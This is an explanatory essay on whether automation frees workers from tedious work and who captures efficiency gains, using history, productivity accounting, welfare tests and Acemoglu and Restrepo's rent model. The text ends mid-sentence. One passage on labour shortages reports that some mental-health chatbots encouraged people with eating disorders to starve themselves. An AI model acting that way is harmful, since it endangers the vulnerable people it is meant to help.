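# Does automation remove tedious work, and who gains from the efficiency?

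## The claim that automation frees people from tedious work

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Firms mostly adopt it to produce more with less labour, but the people who build and buy machines often add that it spares workers the boring part of their day. Engineers have long made this case for robots, and companies now make it for AI software that drafts email, writes code or fills in forms. The argument matters because it presents a saving for the employer as a benefit to the employee. Whether workers do benefit depends on which tasks the machine takes over and what then happens to their hours and pay.

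Roboticists justify robots by pointing to work that is "dull, dirty and dangerous", a phrase so common in their field that it is abbreviated to DDD. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, trace the idea to Japan, where a similar phrase, the "3Ks", described jobs done mostly by migrants and lower-class workers. Employers and AI companies promise that software will take over the routine part of office jobs and let employees move up to "higher value tasks", a phrase Riek and Irani quote from advocates of automation.

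Some workers want the machines too. Riek and Irani, a roboticist and a social scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describe trials of robot prototypes in a hospital and a factory. Staff in both places worried about losing their jobs, and one nurse's first words to the hospital team were "Oh, you're here to take my job away." But staff in both places also thought of ways robots could improve their working conditions.

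In its strongest form, the claim is that some work bores or injures the people who do it, and they do it only because they need the wage. A machine cannot get bored, so nobody loses anything when it takes over that work. Workers keep their jobs without the worst parts, and because the firm now produces more per hour, it can raise pay or reduce working time. On this view, objecting to automation seems to mean defending tedious work that the people doing it would happily give up.

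### History of the claim

The hope that machines will free people from tedious work is ancient. In a discussion of household property in *Politics*, Aristotle imagined a shuttle that could weave by itself and concluded that masters would then have no need of slaves, but he did not consider what would happen to the slaves. In 1891, Oscar Wilde argued that machines should do all monotonous or unpleasant work, from mining coal to cleaning streets, so that people could enjoy leisure or make beautiful things. Wilde was arguing for socialism, and he thought the outcome depended on who owned the machines. Under private property, he wrote, a single machine could put five hundred men out of work and enrich only its owner. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as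 high within a century, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. He expected "technological unemployment", which happens when employers learn to save labour faster than anyone finds new uses for it, to be temporary. He was more worried that most people would not know what to do with their leisure.

People have doubted this claim since at least the first century of factories. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it questionable whether all the mechanical inventions made up to then had lightened anyone's daily toil. He wrote that they had let a larger population live the same life of drudgery while manufacturers made fortunes. Mill still regarded shorter labour as the "legitimate effect" of invention, and expected it once countries had just institutions and slower population growth.

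Marx quoted Mill's remark in *Capital Volume One* and replied that factory owners buy machinery to make goods cheaper and to get more unpaid labour out of the working day, and had never aimed to lighten toil. He cited figures that Lord Ashley gave the House of Commons in 1844, according to which a worker tending a pair of cotton-spinning machines walked eight miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815 and twenty miles or more in 1832. Ashley was campaigning for shorter hours and had reason to choose striking numbers, but Marx also quotes a manufacturer who made the same complaint in 1836. Mill and Marx both accepted that machines could do dull work but doubted that workers would feel any relief.

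### What counts as tedious

A job is a bundle of tasks, which are single activities such as scheduling appointments. Machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs. A receptionist whose software books the appointments still greets visitors and calms those who have waited too long, so automation has changed the job without ending it. In augmentation, a machine helps a person who still does the task and is responsible for it. For example, the receptionist might let a program draft a letter, then correct and sign it. Economists call a task exposed when they estimate that AI could do it or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses AI that way, so a highly exposed job may not have changed at all.

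"Tedious" is the hardest word in this claim to define, because people confuse two senses of it. In the first, work is tedious if it is repetitive and leaves the worker little choice. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar et al., 2026) reviews the social science on the subject and adopts this sense, which an outsider can measure fairly well. In the second, work is tedious if the person doing it finds it dull or pointless, which only that person can report.

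Refuse collection has the features of a dull job, but collectors do not find all of it dull. In US government data, 57 per cent of collectors say that they make repetitive motions continually, and only 39 per cent say that they are free to set their own tasks, priorities or goals. Collectors find the routes and schedules repetitive, but in the field studies that Nakajima and colleagues review, they also enjoy the people on the route and the company of the crew. They name variety as one of the job's attractions, since they inspect the truck, drive it, lift bins and spot badly sorted waste.

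US safety officials recommend the automated side-loading truck because it spares collectors' backs. One driver sits in the cab and moves a hydraulic arm with a joystick. The truck removes the heaviest and most repetitive motion in the job, but it also removes the crew and much of the variety. Nakajima and colleagues infer this loss from what collectors value; they did not interview drivers before and after the change. Their inference is plausible, so removing the task that looks tedious could leave a more tedious job.

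An ethnographer in India found that for some women, walking miles to gather firewood was essential time for company and mutual support, even though the task looks like drudgery.

Work with plenty of variety can also feel pointless. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2023) reports that almost 40 per cent of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world, a complaint that a measure of repetitive work would not detect. He explains that economists have had little to say about this because their textbook model treats all work as a burden that people bear in return for a wage. In that model, any hour of labour saved at the same pay is a gain to the worker, whichever hour it is.

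Roboticists who mention dull work seldom say what they mean by it. Nakajima and colleagues, who work at a robotics institute, searched three databases for peer-reviewed robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that mention dull, dirty and dangerous work, and found 919. Of these, 25 (2.7 per cent) define any of the three terms, and 80 (8.7 per cent) name a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. About a fifth cite a source for the idea, but few of those citations lead to a definition. Most of the specific definitions that exist come from military writing, much of it about drones, where a dull mission is one that outlasts a pilot's endurance or attention. This definition concerns the mission and has little to do with whether the pilot would rather be doing something else.

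This count leaves out books and anything that companies or governments publish. An engineer who builds a mine-clearing robot hardly needs to define "dangerous", and a missing definition does not prove that the engineer picked the wrong task. But papers that rarely name a job are not evidence that robots take the jobs people dislike.

### Five arguments for automation

Riek and Irani set out to refute five arguments they hear from fellow technologists. They borrow a technique from union organising called inoculation, which presents a familiar argument together with the case against it, and they call the result a motivated literature review. They gather evidence for one side, so it is worth asking how a defender of automation could reply.

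The claim that "no one wants those jobs anyway" comes closest to the claim about tedium. Riek and Irani accept it for toxic waste and minefields. For other jobs, they argue that bad conditions are often what make the work dull or dirty. Care for the elderly can be safe and satisfying with proper equipment, time and pay, and repetitive work improves when workers control the pace. They add that sanitation workers and gravediggers usually see themselves in a positive light. A defender of the claim can accept all this and still point out that American refuse collectors suffer injury and illness at 3.6 times the national average, which pride in the work doesn't prevent. Interviews with gravediggers also have a selection problem, because they miss everyone who tried the job and quit. And if workers are the best judges of their own jobs, as Riek and Irani hold, that includes workers who want to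 be rid of a task.

The next argument is that labour shortages make robots necessary. Riek and Irani reply that shortages often have causes that robots don't address, such as low pay, burnout and thin public budgets. Their worst example is mental health care, where companies offered chatbots to make up for missing counsellors and some of the chatbots encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves. The argument for robots is strongest in a country like Japan, whose population is ageing. Higher pay will draw carers into nursing homes there, but largely from other jobs, and it cannot increase the number of young people. This justifies robots for a shortage across a whole economy, but it is a much weaker argument for a single hospital that cannot keep its nurses because it pays them badly.

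Many technologists say they want to augment workers, not replace them. Riek and Irani doubt that augmentation and replacement stay separate. They cite the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski on recruiters at the bank JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise. Both groups worked closely with AI tools for a year and unintentionally automated key elements of their own jobs. A defender of augmentation would note that losing elements of a job is different from losing the job, and Riek and Irani report no layoffs at either firm.

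Their other evidence points in nearly the opposite direction. Some robots meant to help workers are so awkward that the workers abandon them. A Japanese nursing home put its patient-lifting robot in a closet within days, although lifting patients is the kind of heavy task, likely to cause injury, that a robot ought to take over. Residents found the machine uncomfortable, which better engineering might fix. But carers also felt that it took away the most important part of their work, caring for people with their own hands, and better engineering might not change that.

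Automation is also said to bring new and better jobs, and economists call its creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. Riek and Irani cite research that finds displacement, the loss of tasks to machines, has outweighed reinstatement over the past thirty years. They add that many of the new jobs consist of tending machines, like that of the shop assistant who hurries between self-checkouts to punch in override codes and wipe the glass. The same paper also contains the best evidence that automation can free people from tedious work, the journalist Simon Head's comparison of a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, with the American manufacturers Caterpillar and John Deere. All used advanced machine tools. In Chemnitz managers sent specifications to the machinists, who decided how to make the part; in the American plants engineers dictated each step, and quality was worse. The comparison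 covers too few workshops to show how common either pattern is, but it does show that automated work can be good work. The German machinists had strong unions, however, so the finding may not extend to workplaces without them.

The last argument is that automation will give everyone more leisure. Riek and Irani point out that washing machines and refrigerators did not reduce the time Americans spent on housework, because standards of cleanliness rose. Defenders can cite paid work instead, where the working week shortened a great deal until, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, the decline stopped in the 1980s. Even Marx gives an example of shorter hours. In 1844 a mill owner named Robert Gardner cut the day at his two Preston factories from twelve hours to eleven, and about a year later he was getting the same output at the same cost while his workers earned as much as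 before. But the workers gained that hour only because Gardner decided to give it to them. This is close to Riek and Irani's view that machines produce no leisure by themselves, and the two sides may disagree less about the facts than about how often employers will shorten hours without a law or a union to push them.

### The claim in four parts

People who argue about automation and tedious work are often arguing about different things. Suppose a clerk spends ten hours of a forty-hour week copying invoices into a ledger, and her employer buys a program that does the copying. The strong form of the claim that automation frees people from tedious work holds for her only if four statements are true.

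1. The tasks removed are the tedious ones. Copying is tedious by its features, but the clerk may have found it a welcome rest from angry suppliers on the telephone.

2. The tedium is not moved elsewhere. If she now spends six hours a week checking the program's entries for mistakes, most of it has come back in another form. It can also land on someone she never meets, such as a supplier who must retype every invoice into a web form.

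3. The time saved goes to the worker. She might go home earlier or take on work she likes better. She might also get ten more hours of telephone calls.

4. The worker shares in the money. The employer can pass the saving on as higher wages or lower prices, or keep it as profit. And if the firm has four such clerks, their work has shrunk from 160 hours a week to 120, which three clerks could do. For the fourth, the end of the copying may be the end of the job.

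## What efficiency means, and for whom it is measured

Efficiency is the ratio of what comes out of a process to what goes in, so before anyone can say that a machine has made an office more efficient, somebody has to decide what counts as output and what counts as input. That decision is easy for a waterwheel, because both are power and the water cannot gain or lose from the result. A perfect wheel would return all the power it received. In the 1750s the British engineer John Smeaton built model wheels to measure how much of the power in flowing water each design could capture. *The Mantra of Efficiency* (Alexander, 2008) traces the modern meaning of "efficiency" to experiments like his.

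Efficiency is harder to measure in an office, because the workers' labour is one of the inputs. An employer's accounts record forty hours of labour for a clerk who copies invoices, whether she is bored or absorbed.

### One office, three outcomes

In a hypothetical insurance office, ten clerks work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour and settle 1,000 claims a week. The wage bill is $12,000, or $12 a claim. The firm then pays $1,000 a week for software that copies details from claimants' forms into its records, and the same 1,000 claims take 320 hours of work instead of 400. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company can share a gain like this with its staff as higher pay or shorter hours, use it to produce more, or cut staff and keep the surplus.

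| | Clerks | Hours each | Weekly pay each | Claims per clerk | Claims per hour | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 40 | $1,200 | 100 | 2.5 | $12.00 |
| Shorter week at full pay | 10 | 32 | $1,200 | 100 | 3.125 | $13.00 |
| Two clerks dismissed | 8 | 40 | $1,200 | 125 | 3.125 | $10.60 |
| More claims settled | 10 | 40 | $1,200 | 125 | 3.125 | $10.40 |

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by 25 per cent in all three outcomes, so an economist could not tell from that figure alone whether the clerks had gained a day off or two of them had lost their jobs.

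Cost per claim does separate the outcomes. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, defines unit labour cost as hourly pay divided by output per hour. With the shorter week, hourly pay rises 25 per cent to $37.50 and productivity rises by the same percentage, so labour still costs $12 a claim and the software adds a dollar. With the dismissals, labour costs $9.60 a claim. A manager who goes by cost will therefore rank the shorter week, which the clerks like best, last, below even the old office with no software.

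Statisticians can also count the software as an input. Multifactor productivity, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it, compares output with all the inputs combined. If we value every hour at the old wage of $30, the office uses $10,600 of inputs instead of $12,000 with either the shorter week or the dismissals, a productivity gain of about 13 per cent. The $2.40 difference in cost per claim between the two cases is the pay of the two dismissed clerks, spread over 1,000 claims.

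None of these measures describes the clerks' working week. Suppose the 80 hours saved were all copying, eight hours for each clerk. The copying disappears in every outcome, but if the firm dismisses two clerks or takes on more claims, each remaining clerk handles 125 claims instead of 100 and talks to a quarter more people who have had kitchen fires. Only the shorter week removes the copying without giving each clerk more of the rest of the work.

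The firm could also raise output per hour by 25 per cent without software. Suppose the manager sets a target of 125 claims a week, and the clerks meet it by skipping breaks and cutting calls short. This is work intensification, which means more effort or more tasks in each working hour. Output per hour is again 3.125 claims, and the cost falls to $9.60 a claim, lower than in any of the outcomes with software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical notes list workforce effort, technology and managerial skill among the many things that affect its productivity figures. A rise in output per hour therefore does not prove that a machine has made anyone's work lighter.

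### Relief that goes unmeasured

The American measure of labour productivity divides an index of real output by an index of the hours everyone works, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers. According to the latest figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity in businesses outside farming rose 2.1 per cent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The measure does not account for how pleasant the work was.

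A machine can therefore relieve a lot of tedium without changing productivity. Suppose the claims office buys the software and lets its clerks spend the eight hours they each save on phoning claimants to explain decisions, which they enjoy. The office still settles 1,000 claims in 400 hours, so output per hour is unchanged, but the cost per claim has risen to $13. The software costs $12.50 for each of the 80 hours of copying that the clerks have swapped for work they like. If they would each have given up more than that in pay for each hour swapped, the software was worth buying for the relief alone, even if claimants won't pay more for an insurer that phones them.

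Tedious work can also disappear from the figures by moving to people whose hours aren't counted. The US measure of business output excludes households, and a customer who fills in a form is not working for the insurer. If the new software makes each claimant spend just under five minutes typing in details, claimants take on about 80 hours of copying a week between them. That is as much as the clerks no longer do, yet output per hour still rises by 25 per cent.

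Statisticians could not easily fix this flaw, because they can count hours and prices but would have to ask people about boredom. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2014), in *What could possibly be wrong with "efficiency"?*, sees a deeper problem, which is that people who hear the word think of whatever is easiest to measure. Told that a restaurant is efficient, they think of fast service and forget the food. Costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, so in his view a drive for efficiency tends to become a drive to cut costs. He was arguing against Herbert Simon, who had called efficiency a neutral concept because you choose the benefits you want and efficiency only means getting them at the lowest cost. Simon's defenders can say that anyone who forgets the food has measured badly and should measure better. That is logically right, but if people usually make the same mistake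 in the same direction, the concept will not be neutral when managers use it, and they will miss things that are hard to measure, such as boredom.

### Code written and software shipped

The choice of output can matter as much as the choice of cost. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools from 2022 onwards. The earliest tools suggested code as the developer typed, later ones wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the newest could work on a task alone. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier.

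Developers who had adopted all three generations of the tools made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes to code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects, but made only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install and use. Lines of code rose most, to about seventeen times the earlier level. So the tools raised a developer's output by 30 per cent or by more than 1,600 per cent, depending on what one counts as output. Users may have gained even less. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, though hardly at all in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

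Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the people at later stages, who must review the code, merge it and decide when a version is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI at one stage and human effort at the next. This is low, meaning that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two inputs count equally, doubling the supply of code while the reviewers do no more work raises output at that stage by about 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 per cent.

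Since this was not an experiment, some developers may have taken up a tool just as they started a busy project. To guard against this, the economists matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use. They also counted output per developer, not per hour, so they could not tell whether developers worked faster or longer. The gap between code and releases could also narrow if newer tools take over more of the reviewing. Still, the paper gives good reason not to take any single productivity figure for AI at face value. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and concluded that studies measure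 productivity in too many different ways for their results to be combined.

### Winners who could pay the losers

Economists often judge whether a change is efficient by its effect on everyone involved. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This test is attractive because it doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But according to Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, almost no change that affects many people passes it.

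In the claims office, the dismissals fail because two clerks lose their jobs. The shorter week at full pay also fails, because the firm spends $1,000 a week more for the same number of claims. It would pass if the clerks took $1,100 for 32 hours instead of $1,200 for 40. The firm would then spend $12,000 as before, and any clerk who valued eight free hours at more than $100 would be better off. Settling more claims passes if each of the 250 extra claims is worth more to the firm than the $4 it costs, and if the clerks do not mind the extra conversations.

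Economists wanted a test that would let them recommend more than this. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces their eventual test to an argument over the Corn Laws, British restrictions on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal benefited people who bought bread and hurt landlords. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod argued that one could say the country as a whole had gained only by treating everybody as equal in some sense, which Lionel Robbins had already said economists were not entitled to do. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need to. A change is an improvement, he wrote, if the people who gain could more than compensate the people who lose. John Hicks took up the idea the same year, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change can pass even if the losers are never compensated.

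By this test the dismissals may well be efficient. The firm saves $1,400 a week, or $700 for each dismissed clerk. If both clerks find new jobs at $1,000 a week, they lose $200 each, and the firm could make up their losses and still be $1,000 ahead. If the best each clerk can find is worth less than $500 a week, the firm could not cover the losses and the dismissals fail the test. In the first case the dismissals pass even if the firm pays the clerks nothing, so an economist can correctly call them efficient although each clerk is $200 a week poorer.

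Supporters of the test reply that, without it, a single landlord could have vetoed cheap bread. They can add that an economy which makes many such changes will eventually benefit most people, since those who lose from one change are likely to gain from others. This is plausible, but much less so if the same people keep losing. Free trade is the best-known case. Glick and Lozada cite a 2012 survey in which none of a panel of prominent economists disagreed that free trade makes an economy more efficient and that its long-run gains exceed any losses. Glick and Lozada object that this reasoning ignores how the gains are distributed, which is also part of human welfare.

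Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* offers a simple way to settle such doubts. If the winners can afford to compensate the losers, they can offer to do so, and if the losers freely accept, that would show nobody is worse off. This is hardly practical for free trade, because the losers are numerous and scattered, but it is quite practical for an office with two redundant clerks, where the firm could ask for volunteers and offer them money to leave.

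### Whether efficiency is good in itself

In early nineteenth-century Paris, Gérard-Joseph Christian of the Conservatoire des Arts et Métiers studied manufacturing, mining and farm machines. According to Sutton's (2009) review of Alexander's book, Christian envisioned perfect machines that would free workers from unpleasant labour, so arguments for efficiency have promised relief from bad work for about two hundred years. Efficiency became a craze in America after 1910, when the consultant Harrington Emerson testified that better methods could save the railways a million dollars a day. Within five years the word was appearing in advertisements and church bulletins. According to Woodslane's summary of the book, Alexander argues that these uses of efficiency share a pursuit of mastery through surveillance, discipline and control.

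Her most troubling case is American slavery. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations were efficient businesses, which set off a furious academic dispute. An economist can correctly calculate a plantation's cotton output per hour of labour. But if efficiency were good in itself, a well-run plantation would be at least slightly better than a wasteful one, and hardly anyone believes that. The plantation looks efficient only because its accounts omit the harm to the enslaved, and that harm is hard to value. Enslaved people owned almost nothing with which to buy their freedom, though a free person might refuse any sum to give it up. The Kaldor-Hicks test can therefore give opposite answers depending on what people own to begin with.

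Engineers who value efficiency can disagree about what it is for. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded every quality they presented as desirable. Efficiency appeared in 84 per cent of the papers, but only 15 per cent of those valued needing few resources. The researchers mostly wanted efficient methods so that they could train bigger models on more data. None of the papers offered evidence that efficiency could help people with few resources or reduce the use of hardware and energy. Birhane and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it overall. The sample is small and predates the current generation of AI, but the choice is similar to the one in the claims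 office, where the firm can use the gain to reduce work or to process more claims.

The case for efficiency is strongest when one considers the people harmed by waste. If the claims office has a backlog of 5,000 claims, 250 extra settlements a week would clear it in twenty weeks, and families wait for the money to repair their homes until their claims are settled. The reviewer of Alexander's book in Times Higher Education's *Slaves and Nazis* similarly did not see its point, because the world will need much more efficient machines and behaviour to deal with climate change. Low prices also matter most to people with little money. If the insurer cuts a premium by $50, a household on $20,000 a year saves a quarter of one per cent of its income, ten times the proportion that a household on $200,000 saves. Clerks who object to a cheaper way of settling claims may be asking poorer people to pay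 for their jobs. This argument is strong, though it depends on the insurer actually cutting the premium.

The economist Arthur Okun, in *Equality and Efficiency: The Big Tradeoff* (1975), accepted that efficiency and equality are both worth having and asked how much of one to give up for the other. He compared taxing the rich to help the poor to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because some of it is lost to administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. He asked readers how big a leak they would accept, and in his own example he would have accepted up to 60 per cent. Such leaks are also a weakness in the Kaldor-Hicks test, which assumes that compensation costs nothing to deliver. If 40 per cent of the claims office's $1,400 leaked away before it reached the two dismissed clerks, each would receive $420 a week instead of $700, and would need a new job paying at least $780 to be as well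 off as before.

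## How firms decide which tasks to automate

The insurance office's software cost $12.50 for each hour of copying it replaced, and a clerk's hour cost $30. That saving was enough to justify the purchase, so the manager didn't need to ask whether the clerks disliked copying. If a clerk's hour had cost $12, the software would have lost the firm money, however much the clerks hated the work.

### The cost rule

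Many economists now model production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a worker or a machine. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue that machines replace people in particular tasks, and that models built on this idea make more plausible predictions than older ones, in which new technology simply makes labour or capital more productive.

In these models, the firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Suppose a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* dollars an hour and completes *b* units. A unit costs *w/a* dollars by hand and *r/b* dollars by machine, so the firm automates the task when *r/b* is less than *w/a*. For example, the firm will use a machine that works three times as fast as a person if its hourly cost is less than three times the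 person's wage.

Gans (2025), in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, states the rule for automation in terms of the machine's opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use. A firm that can use scarce computing power to design drugs will not use it to sort invoices that a clerk can sort cheaply.

Under this rule, tedium affects the decision only if it makes the worker more expensive, which happens when bored workers demand higher pay, leave more often or make more mistakes.

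### What boredom costs an employer

Someone who could earn $18 an hour in a pleasant shop will want more than $18 to spend the day copying numbers. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential. Its size depends on the worker's alternatives as well as on the task. If the worker's other options are just as dull, the employer can fill the job at $18, but someone with savings might refuse it even at $30. A low wage for a dull task is therefore poor evidence that people do not mind doing it.

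Turnover and mistakes may not cost the employer much, because engineers can design dull work to keep both cheap. MIT Work of the Future (2020), a research brief, describes assembly lines on which each operator repeats a simple step of 25 to 30 seconds, such as putting in a screw or a battery, while a conveyor belt sets the pace. The operators do not talk to one another and change stations only every month or two. The engineers aim to make the tasks mistake-proof. One operator asked why he should feel proud of a job that took him 15 minutes to learn. A firm can replace him cheaply, so the features that make his work dull also hold down the costs that might have justified a robot.

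Turnover can still change whether a firm automates a task. Suppose a dull task pays $18 an hour and each worker who quits costs the firm $2,000 to replace. If workers stay for 500 hours on average, turnover adds $4 an hour, for a total of $22. If they stay for only 250 hours, turnover adds $8, for a total of $26, and a machine that costs $25 an hour becomes cheaper.

But the employer could also raise pay. *The Payoffs of Higher Pay* examines a Fortune 500 company that introduced a $15-an-hour minimum wage, which affected some warehouses more than others. An extra $1 an hour, or 5.5 per cent, halved departures, reduced absenteeism by 18.6 per cent and raised the number of boxes each worker moved per hour by 5.7 per cent. The labour cost of moving a box therefore did not rise. Higher pay made workers more willing to stay, but it did not remove the task of moving boxes.

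### Worker rent

Some workers earn more than they could in their next best job, an excess economists call a worker rent. Licensing rules, union contracts and custom can create rents, as can employers who pay above the going rate so that workers have something to lose if they slack. A pay premium for unpleasant work is not a rent, because it only compensates for a drawback of the job.

Suppose a dull task pays $18 an hour, and the people who do it have no better alternative. A pleasant task pays $40, of which $10 is rent, because the people who do it could earn $30 elsewhere. A machine can do either task for $25 an hour, at the same speed as a person. The firm would lose $7 an hour by automating the dull task and save $15 by automating the pleasant one, so it automates the pleasant one. The worker who did that task loses $10 an hour, and the economy as a whole gains $5.

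Now suppose the machine costs $35 an hour. The firm still saves $5 an hour by automating the pleasant task, but the worker still loses $10, so the economy loses $5 because a $35 machine is replacing labour worth $30 elsewhere. Any machine that costs between $30 and $40 causes a loss like this, and the firm has no reason to consider it because the worker bears it.

A third task shows the difference between rent and the premium for unpleasant work. It also pays $40, but the extra $10 compensates the worker for monotony, so a worker who moves to an ordinary $30 job is no worse off.

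| Task | Machine cost per hour | Firm gains | Worker loses | Economy gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull, pays $18 | $25 or $35 | Firm does not automate | – | – |
| Pleasant, pays $40 including $10 rent | $25 | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Pleasant, pays $40 including $10 rent | $35 | $5 | $10 | –$5 |
| Monotonous, pays $40 including $10 premium | $25 | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Monotonous, pays $40 including $10 premium | $35 | $5 | $0 | $5 |

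If a monotonous task and a pleasant task both pay $40, a firm makes the same decision about each because it considers only the wage. Automating the monotonous task frees workers from tedium, as people hope, but automating the pleasant one can leave the economy poorer.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) presents a model of the whole economy based on this idea. In the model, if new machines are equally likely to suit high-rent and low-rent tasks, firms adopt them disproportionately for the high-rent ones, where they save most. Both rents and pay premiums for unpleasant work encourage firms to automate. A planner who wanted the best outcome for everyone would also automate unpleasant or dangerous work, but would give people more of the high-rent work.

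Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. A firm hires people for a $40 job only as long as each one adds at least $40 of output, so overpaid jobs employ too few people even before automation. When automation pushes someone from such a job into one where an extra worker adds only $30, output falls by $10, and the saving from the machine may not cover that loss. Customers gain from lower prices, but the model already counts their gain as part of the saving.

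The argument depends on the wage staying at $40. When the $35 machine becomes available, the worker could offer to stay for $34, which would leave both sides better off than automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that wages do not adjust fully. A national union contract may forbid the cut, and an employer who pays well to get careful work may get less careful work if it cuts pay. The two economists acknowledge that the inefficiency disappears if workers and employers negotiate an efficient level of employment.

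Managers have little reason to worry about lost productivity when automation raises profits. *Study*, an MIT News article (Dizikes, 2026), gives the example of a firm that installs inefficient call-centre technology to cut its wage bill, and becomes less productive but more profitable. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes.

### American evidence from 1980 to 2016

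Acemoglu and Restrepo had no direct record of which tasks American firms automated, so they inferred this from other data. They assumed that machines took over only routine tasks, and that within an industry every group of workers lost such tasks at the same rate. For 49 industries, they estimated how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced workers' share of income. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and worked out what share of its tasks each group had lost, based on the industries and routine jobs its members worked in during 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

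To measure lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared workers at different pay levels within each group. They reasoned that workers near the bottom of a group's pay range earned no rent, so any fall in their wages reflected lower demand for that kind of worker. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages near the bottom fell by about 16 per cent relative to less affected groups. Between the 70th and 90th percentiles, wages fell by 25 to 30 per cent, and they attribute the extra fall to the disappearance of high-rent jobs.

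Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimate against other signs of rent, including how much pay people lost after losing a job and how rarely workers quit. Depending on the method, the automated jobs had paid 19 to 45 per cent more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. They settled on 35 per cent.

They then put these figures into a model in which workers who lose tasks compete for other workers' tasks. In the model, automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the affected workers and 10 from lost rents. Cheaper production raised multifactor productivity by about 3 per cent over the period, but lost rents offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

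A simple calculation comes close to the full model's result that lost rents offset 90 per cent of the saving. If a firm pays $135 in wages for a task, of which $35 is rent, and a machine does the task for 30 per cent less, the firm saves $40.50 by automating. The workers move to jobs that pay $100 and lose $35. The net gain to the economy is $5.50, so lost rents offset about 86 per cent of the saving.

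The calculated offset depends heavily on the size of the rent and the cost saving. If rent is 20 per cent instead of 35, the full model gives an offset of 60 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, lost rents exceed the savings and automation reduces productivity by almost half a per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the 30 per cent cost saving from research on industrial robots and applied it to every technology because they lacked data on the others. If machines saved 50 per cent, the simple calculation would give an offset of only about half.

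The pay that workers lost may have been compensation for dull or exhausting factory jobs rather than rent, in which case losing it did less harm. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this with a 1977 survey in which workers described their hours, comfort, autonomy and sense of meaning. After they removed the part of pay that job quality could explain, their estimate of rent fell from 37 to 28 per cent. But the survey scores are averages for whole industries, so they could miss a tedious job in a generally decent industry.

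The evidence on quitting is more convincing. Workers have no special reason to stay in a job if its high pay only makes up for unpleasant work, but they seldom leave one that pays more than they would need to accept it. Automation moved people out of jobs that workers rarely left and into jobs that they left more often. This suggests that people wanted to keep their original jobs overall, even if some of the tasks were tedious.

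The measure of automation is less reliable, because labour's share of income may have fallen for other reasons in the industries that bought the most machines. Weaker unions, for example, would have reduced rents even without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for each group's share of manufacturing jobs, but this solves only part of the problem. Their data end in 2016, and the assumption that machines take only routine tasks would be hard to defend for today's AI, which writes software and proves theorems.

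### Tasks that depend on one another

The cost rule considers each task separately, but the tasks in a job often affect one another. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which poor work on one task reduces the value of all the others. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Suppose a clerk has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the day's work is the product of the four qualities. If she spends two hours on each task, the value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If a machine takes over one task, she can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three, and their qualities multiply to about 19. If we ignore its price, the machine is then worth using as long as its quality is above about 0.84, which is less than half of the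 clerk's 2.

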